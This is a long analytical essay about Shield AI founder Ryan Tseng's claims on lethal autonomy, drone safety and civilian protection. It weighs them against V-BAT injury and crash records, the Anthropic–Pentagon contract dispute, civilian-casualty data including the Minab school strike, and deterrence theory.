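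Arming the drone doesn't have to break Tseng's rule either. A laser-guided missile steers toward a spot of laser light on the target, and the V-BAT can carry the laser that makes the spot. If an operator watches the video, picks the target and gives the order to fire, a human has made the decision, just as the crew of a Predator does. Because the rule is about who chooses the target, even an unarmed drone could break it if its software picked targets and passed them to a gun that fired automatically.

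The difficulty comes when the radio link fails. Tseng says that the enemy jams GPS and communications on "every single mission in Ukraine", and Hivemind's main selling point is that the aircraft can continue its mission without them. But an operator who has lost the video can't approve a strike. The drone could hold its fire, which would make the missile useless on many of the missions Shield AI designed it for. Or it could attack a target that someone approved before the link failed, even though the target may since have moved or civilians may now be next to it. Tseng didn't discuss this case with MacColl or with Masters of Scale. In June, Shield AI (2026) announced that it and the company Destinus had demonstrated "autonomous collaborative strike" on an interceptor. The term could describe either a weapon that flies itself to a target someone has chosen or one that chooses its own target.

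### Anthropic's attempt to set limits

Anthropic tried a position between refusing military work and trusting the customer. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 but still barred customers from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The first limit is close to Tseng's rule, except that Anthropic put it in a contract.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. AEI, a Washington think tank, lists the threatened penalties as cancellation, a "supply chain risk" label, or compelled cooperation under the Defense Production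 Act. Anthropic refused on February 26, and Hegseth applied the label on March 3. Rosen (2026), in *Expert Comment*, pointed out that this step was unprecedented against an American company.

The Pentagon argued that companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime or while preparing for war. That argument is serious and resembles Tseng's own deference to the State Department. A buyer can object to a supplier's veto over something it never plans to do, so the argument doesn't show that the Pentagon wants machines to decide whom to kill. Still, if Pentagon policy already reserved every lethal decision for a human, as Tseng says, the limit on weapons would have restricted it very little in practice.

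Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and the results so far conflict. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; the court's opinion). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s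 Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

Tseng doesn't seem to have taken a side. The host of Masters of Scale brought up the dispute when he asked what people misunderstand about AI in war, and Tseng replied with his point about science fiction films and never mentioned Anthropic. Luckey, by contrast, said he would have treated the company more forcefully than the Pentagon did (Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026)).

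Tseng may just be careful about his customers. But the dispute matters for his rule on lethal force, because he defends the rule by saying that Shield AI and the Pentagon have the same policy. Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when a supplier and the Pentagon disagree. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, but Shield AI's end users have all been governments, so it would find it much harder to hold out. An engineer who would take the job only because of the "100%" rule should ask Tseng whether it appears in the company's contracts or only in its own policy.

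## Does the work protect service members and civilians?

An engineer who accepts Tseng's rule on lethal force still needs to know whether machines like Shield AI's protect service members and civilians as he claims. The evidence that they do is strongest for soldiers, though more of it comes from uncrewed aircraft in general than from Nova.

### Nova and the soldiers outside the door

When soldiers clear a building, a defender only has to aim at the door and wait, so Nova went in first. As it flew from room to room, it drew a floor plan using a camera and a laser scanner. It sent the plan and live video to a phone, where the operator could mark people, weapons and suspicious boxes for the rest of the team. The first version covered about 2,000 square feet a minute. It could be useful even if a defender shot it down, because the team would then know somebody was inside.

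It could also have helped other people in the building. In Fallujah in 2004, some US Marines who found an insurgent in a house would pull back and flatten it with a tank or an armored bulldozer. Tseng has described watching a 2012 raid in Afghanistan in which American troops, under fire from a house, called in an air strike. In the rubble they found a family that the fighters had been holding hostage.

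Evidence that Nova saved lives is hard to find outside Shield AI. Cushman's *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* repeats the company's statement that US and allied special forces have used the drone in combat since 2018, but the details of those missions are mostly classified. The story of the platoon and the suicide bomber comes from Shield AI's 2023 letter. It may well be true, but no official account of it seems to be public. Even an honest count of lives saved would require guessing what the soldiers would have done without the drone, since some would have sent in a dog or surrounded the house and waited.

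Losses of larger drones are better evidence for the general idea. Tseng told Masters of Scale that the US has lost 40 Predators and Reapers since October 2023, 26 shot down by the Houthis in Yemen and 14 lost in the conflict with Iran. None had a pilot aboard. Uncrewed machines can also rescue people. In June 2026 a sea drone picked up the two crew members of an Apache helicopter that had been shot down, the first such rescue by the US military, according to CBS News' *American service member killed in Iraq*. Shield AI made neither the Predators nor the Reapers, and the CBS report doesn't name the sea drone's maker.

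The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty to use an uncrewed aircraft when it can do a justified job as well as a crewed one, because they shouldn't order anyone to take a pointless risk. I think most people would accept this about Nova. However, the argument only covers missions that were justified anyway, not those a commander would have skipped if a pilot's life had been at stake.

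### Injuries and crashes

The V-BAT has injured people it was supposed to protect. In April 2024 one tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A sailor rushed to catch it and grabbed the propeller, which cut off the tops of three of his fingers. Navy investigators found that it took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services because the phone signal was poor, according to a summary Mathews obtained. They also found that Shield AI's preflight briefing didn't include sufficient emergency instructions and that its training for tip-overs had no practical exercises. The Navy redacted most of the other findings. Shield AI says a qualified employee treated the sailor on the spot and started taking him to a hospital immediately.

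All V-BATs, including those on operations, stayed on the ground for two weeks. Shield AI put a warning on the duct around the propeller and required hands-on practice. It later introduced a way to launch and land the aircraft with nobody near it, which is a much better fix than the warning. The company blames the accident for missing its 2025 revenue target by $100 million.

Shield AI had some warning, because a former quality assurance manager sued in 2022, citing the danger of propeller injuries, according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* (2026). Tseng responded to the accident by saying that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", according to a 2025 Forbes article quoted by eWeek. That is a weak defense, because a company can blame almost any injury on someone who broke the procedures, and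 in 2024 the procedures and the training were part of the problem.

Another V-BAT injury occurred on May 12, 2026, when the drone's propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian naval official and fractured a third during a Shield AI training exercise off Texas. The company said someone had violated safety procedures but didn't say how. Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Reuters (2026), which first reported the injury, also found that more than 50 of the roughly 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet had been destroyed in 18 months of testing and training. Shield AI replied that customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that mishaps are common with this type of drone.

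A crash with nobody aboard is much better than one with a pilot aboard, and companies test aircraft partly to find out what breaks them. But uncrewed aircraft can hurt other people. In one test, a V-BAT failed to detect a Cessna carrying two Shield AI employees and the young son of one of them, and they had to steer out of its way.

Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, makes the most serious allegation. He says the company falsified or removed data in its crash reports and told the Greek military that a drone was flying itself when a person was piloting it. He also says it fired him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and no court has ruled on them. If Miller is right, Tseng's assurance that the military certifies these systems is less convincing, because certification depends on accurate data.

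### Tseng's figures on civilian deaths

Tseng offers mainly two figures as evidence that the US military spares civilians. He told Masters of Scale that for every Hellfire missile fired from a Predator, "we turned off the mission 25 times more" because of the risk to civilians or doubts about who was in a building. He conceded that the military makes mistakes but said it has "1,000 times more wins than mistakes". He gave no source for either figure, though the first seems to come from his time in Afghanistan.

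Calling off 25 missions shows restraint, but civilians have died in missions that went ahead. On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours, believing the driver was helping to prepare another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake more than two weeks later. Analysts had done much of what Tseng describes but still misread what they saw. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law and blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias.

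The thousandfold figure is hard to test because Tseng didn't define a mistake. If he meant a strike that kills civilians, he is wrong even by the military's own numbers. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal compared official and independent records of the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq. The US-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 strikes. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes and found civilian deaths in about one in five. Their sample came from a few areas and may not represent the whole war, but the official rate alone is six times as high as one in 1,000. Tseng could reply that some strikes kill civilians without being mistakes, since the laws of war allow some incidental deaths. That definition would make his figure defensible, but it would leave out many of the deaths that worry the people he is trying to persuade.

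### The strike on the school in Minab

The 2026 war with Iran is a harder test because it began long after Tseng left the Navy. On its first morning, February 28, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

Pentagon investigators attributed the strike on an Iranian school to old imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting, has more detail. The US had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly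 colored walls and a soccer field, and an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at the command running the war expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag outdated information. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

The system grew out of the program that Google's employees protested against in 2018. The danger came partly from people trusting the software to catch an error it missed. Shield AI didn't make the system, but Tseng had cited Tomahawk missiles to the senators as a reassuring precedent. The two Tomahawks used in this case apparently flew where their operators sent them, so a more accurate missile would have hit the same school.

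Tseng could fairly argue that a surveillance drone overhead would have shown children in the yard. He tells a story about a friend, a fighter pilot over Syria, who had clearance to bomb a camp where a drone had confirmed more than a hundred fighters. The pilot felt that something was wrong and waited, although he had only minutes of fuel left. Then dozens of children walked out of the compound, which was also a school. The story supports more surveillance of targets, but a drone was already watching this one, and the children survived because the pilot hesitated.

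In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the results of the inquiry. By September, the US hadn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Tseng's trust in the military would be easier to share if the military published its mistakes promptly.

Counts of civilians killed in the war's first 40 days vary widely. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* cites counts of 1,030 from Hengaw, a human rights group in Norway, and 1,701 from HRANA, a US-based one. Amnesty International USA cites an official figure of at least 2,362. All three combine deaths from American and Israeli strikes, so none gives an error rate for the US alone.

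### Whether precision reduces the killing

Civilian deaths depend on both the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike. If better targeting halves the deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by half. Tseng promotes the V-BAT, which costs about a fortieth as much as a Predator, partly by saying that "you can run a lot more operations for the same price".

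The precision of earlier drones may have led to more strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under Barack Obama. That doesn't prove precision caused the increase, because the number of available drones and the government's view of the threat also changed. Some of those strikes may also have replaced ground raids or heavier bombing that would have killed more people.

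Drones are not always the safer option for civilians. Larry Lewis, a military analyst with access to classified records, found that in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011, drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He thought better training for drone crews could help, and his finding suggests that how people use a drone can matter more than the quality of its cameras.

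The war with Iran shows that care suffers when the pace of strikes rises. HRA's *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), published by the group behind HRANA, records at least 252 civilians killed on March 9 in almost 400 American and Israeli strikes. At Tseng's ratio, commanders would have called off about 10,000 other missions that day. His ratio applies to a slower war, in which analysts could watch one building for hours. He expects future wars to involve millions of drones, and it is hard to see who would watch their targets that closely.

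### Use in Gaza, Ukraine and elsewhere

Accounts differ on how Israel used Nova in October 2023. The company told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Times Free Press, that Israeli forces used it to search buildings Hamas had attacked for barricaded gunmen and civilian victims. Mathews reports that they used it to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. Both accounts can be true, and both fit Nova's purpose of going in before soldiers do. Looking for wounded civilians closely matches the company's stated mission. Scouting a tunnel protects the soldiers, but its effect on civilians depends on what the army does next, and no public information connects particular Nova flights to later attacks.

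Ukraine is Tseng's best case because it is defending itself against an invasion. Shield AI says that in 2025 alone its V-BATs flew more than 35 missions there and found more than 200 Russian targets. One V-BAT helped destroy a barracks housing crews who flew small attack drones. In May 2025 a UN commission found that Russian forces in Kherson had used such drones to hunt civilians, which it called a crime against humanity. Strikes on crews like these can therefore protect civilians as well as soldiers. No independent tally shows how many of the targets Ukraine hit, or whether any civilians died.

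There is even less evidence about Hivemind-guided weapons. Ryan Tseng told Aviation Week that they hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. That may be very good under jamming, but it means up to a quarter miss, and he did not say publicly where those land.

Tseng's figure of 25 canceled missions also covers only American forces, while about two-thirds of the company's revenue last year came from abroad. The V-BAT's buyers include the Netherlands, Japan, Romania and Egypt. Some of them may be just as careful, but he has offered no comparable figures.

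### Whether drones would have stopped the invasion of Ukraine

Tseng's largest claim about saving lives is that Putin would not have invaded Ukraine if it had put hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week beforehand. Scholars call this deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to hurt the attacker afterward.

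The political scientist John Mearsheimer made a good argument for the claim in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), long before anyone built such drones. He argued that governments tend to attack when they expect a quick, easy victory and to hold back when they expect a long war of attrition. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days. Its long columns of vehicles would have been easy targets for small attack drones, which have since made it very dangerous to drive near the front. Amy Zegart, another political scientist, has argued that drones also make threats more believable, because a country can keep fighting with them for a long time.

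But Putin would have had to believe the drones would work. In February 2022 nobody had yet seen what hundreds of thousands of small drones could do to an army, which only the war itself showed. Putin badly underestimated Ukraine's soldiers, so he could easily have underestimated its drones too. A week was also very late, with well over 100,000 Russian troops already in position. Moscow might have treated the drones' sudden arrival as a reason to strike first. When Ukraine used a single Turkish-made drone against a separatist gun in October 2021, the Kremlin complained that such weapons could destabilize the area.

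Tseng's example also gives the drones to only one side. He predicts that every modern military will announce a million-drone force within five years. In that case Russia would have had them too, and the border would have been safer only if drones help defenders more than attackers. They clearly help both. Early in the Iran war, an Iranian drone killed six American service members at a command center in Kuwait, according to ABC News' *Survivor of deadly Kuwait drone attack speaks out from hospital* (2026). Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in 2022 that drones had not revolutionized war, because air defenses and jamming could still stop them. They were writing mostly about larger drones, and the fighting in Ukraine has weakened their case, but each side there keeps finding ways to defeat the other's latest model.

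Michael Horowitz, who studies military technology, has raised a different worry about autonomy. If machines fight faster than people can decide, a government may fear it will lose unless it attacks first. Rivals also can't inspect each other's software the way they can count missiles, so each may assume the worst and build more. In a 2020 war game at RAND, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

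However, in war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. So drones may make each incident less dangerous, but governments are tempted into more incidents because drones are cheap and don't put pilots at risk.

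I find Tseng's argument more plausible for Taiwan than for Ukraine in 2022. Chinese leaders have watched the war in Ukraine, and an invasion fleet would have to cross a wide strait in full view. Taiwan has committed about $3 billion to making drones, and Shield AI has an agreement with a Taiwanese aerospace company, according to *Developing Taiwan’s Drone Ecosystem*, a German Marshall Fund podcast episode with Tseng. But if there is no invasion, it will be very hard to tell whether the drones prevented one.

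### Whether Tseng profits from war

In the Masters of Scale exchange about whether war is good for business, the host pointed out that the munitions used in Iran will need replacing. Tseng replied that it is wrong to think unrest is good for defense companies, and that "that's not why they do it". He said countries with different values will always have friction and sometimes settle it by war. He also quoted a company motto, "The greatest victory requires no war", and compared the industry to phone makers, who improve their products because their rivals do.

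This answers a charge about motives, and I see no reason to think he wants wars. But people can hate war and still earn more because of it. Mathews writes that the war in Ukraine "really put V-BAT on the map". In *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*, Mathews (2026) reported in March that Shield AI forecast revenue for the year about 80 percent above 2025.

A better reply would be that a company selling deterrence can do well in peacetime, though its customers still have to fear a war. Shield AI benefits when officials believe that China is catching up and that drones would stop an invasion, and Tseng spends much of his time telling them so. In 2023 the company was spending more than $1 million a year on lobbying, and before a trip to Capitol Hill he joked to his lobbyists, "go reform the acquisition system".

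Tseng and his brother are "still significant shareholders", according to the company, which wouldn't disclose their voting power. At Shield AI's latest valuation, even a small stake would be worth a fortune. This financial interest matters for the claims that outsiders can't check, such as Nova's rescues and the V-BAT's results in Ukraine. It doesn't make his claims false, and he held similar views when the company was worth almost nothing. Shield AI could help by publishing its full crash data and asking the military to confirm at least one of the rescues.
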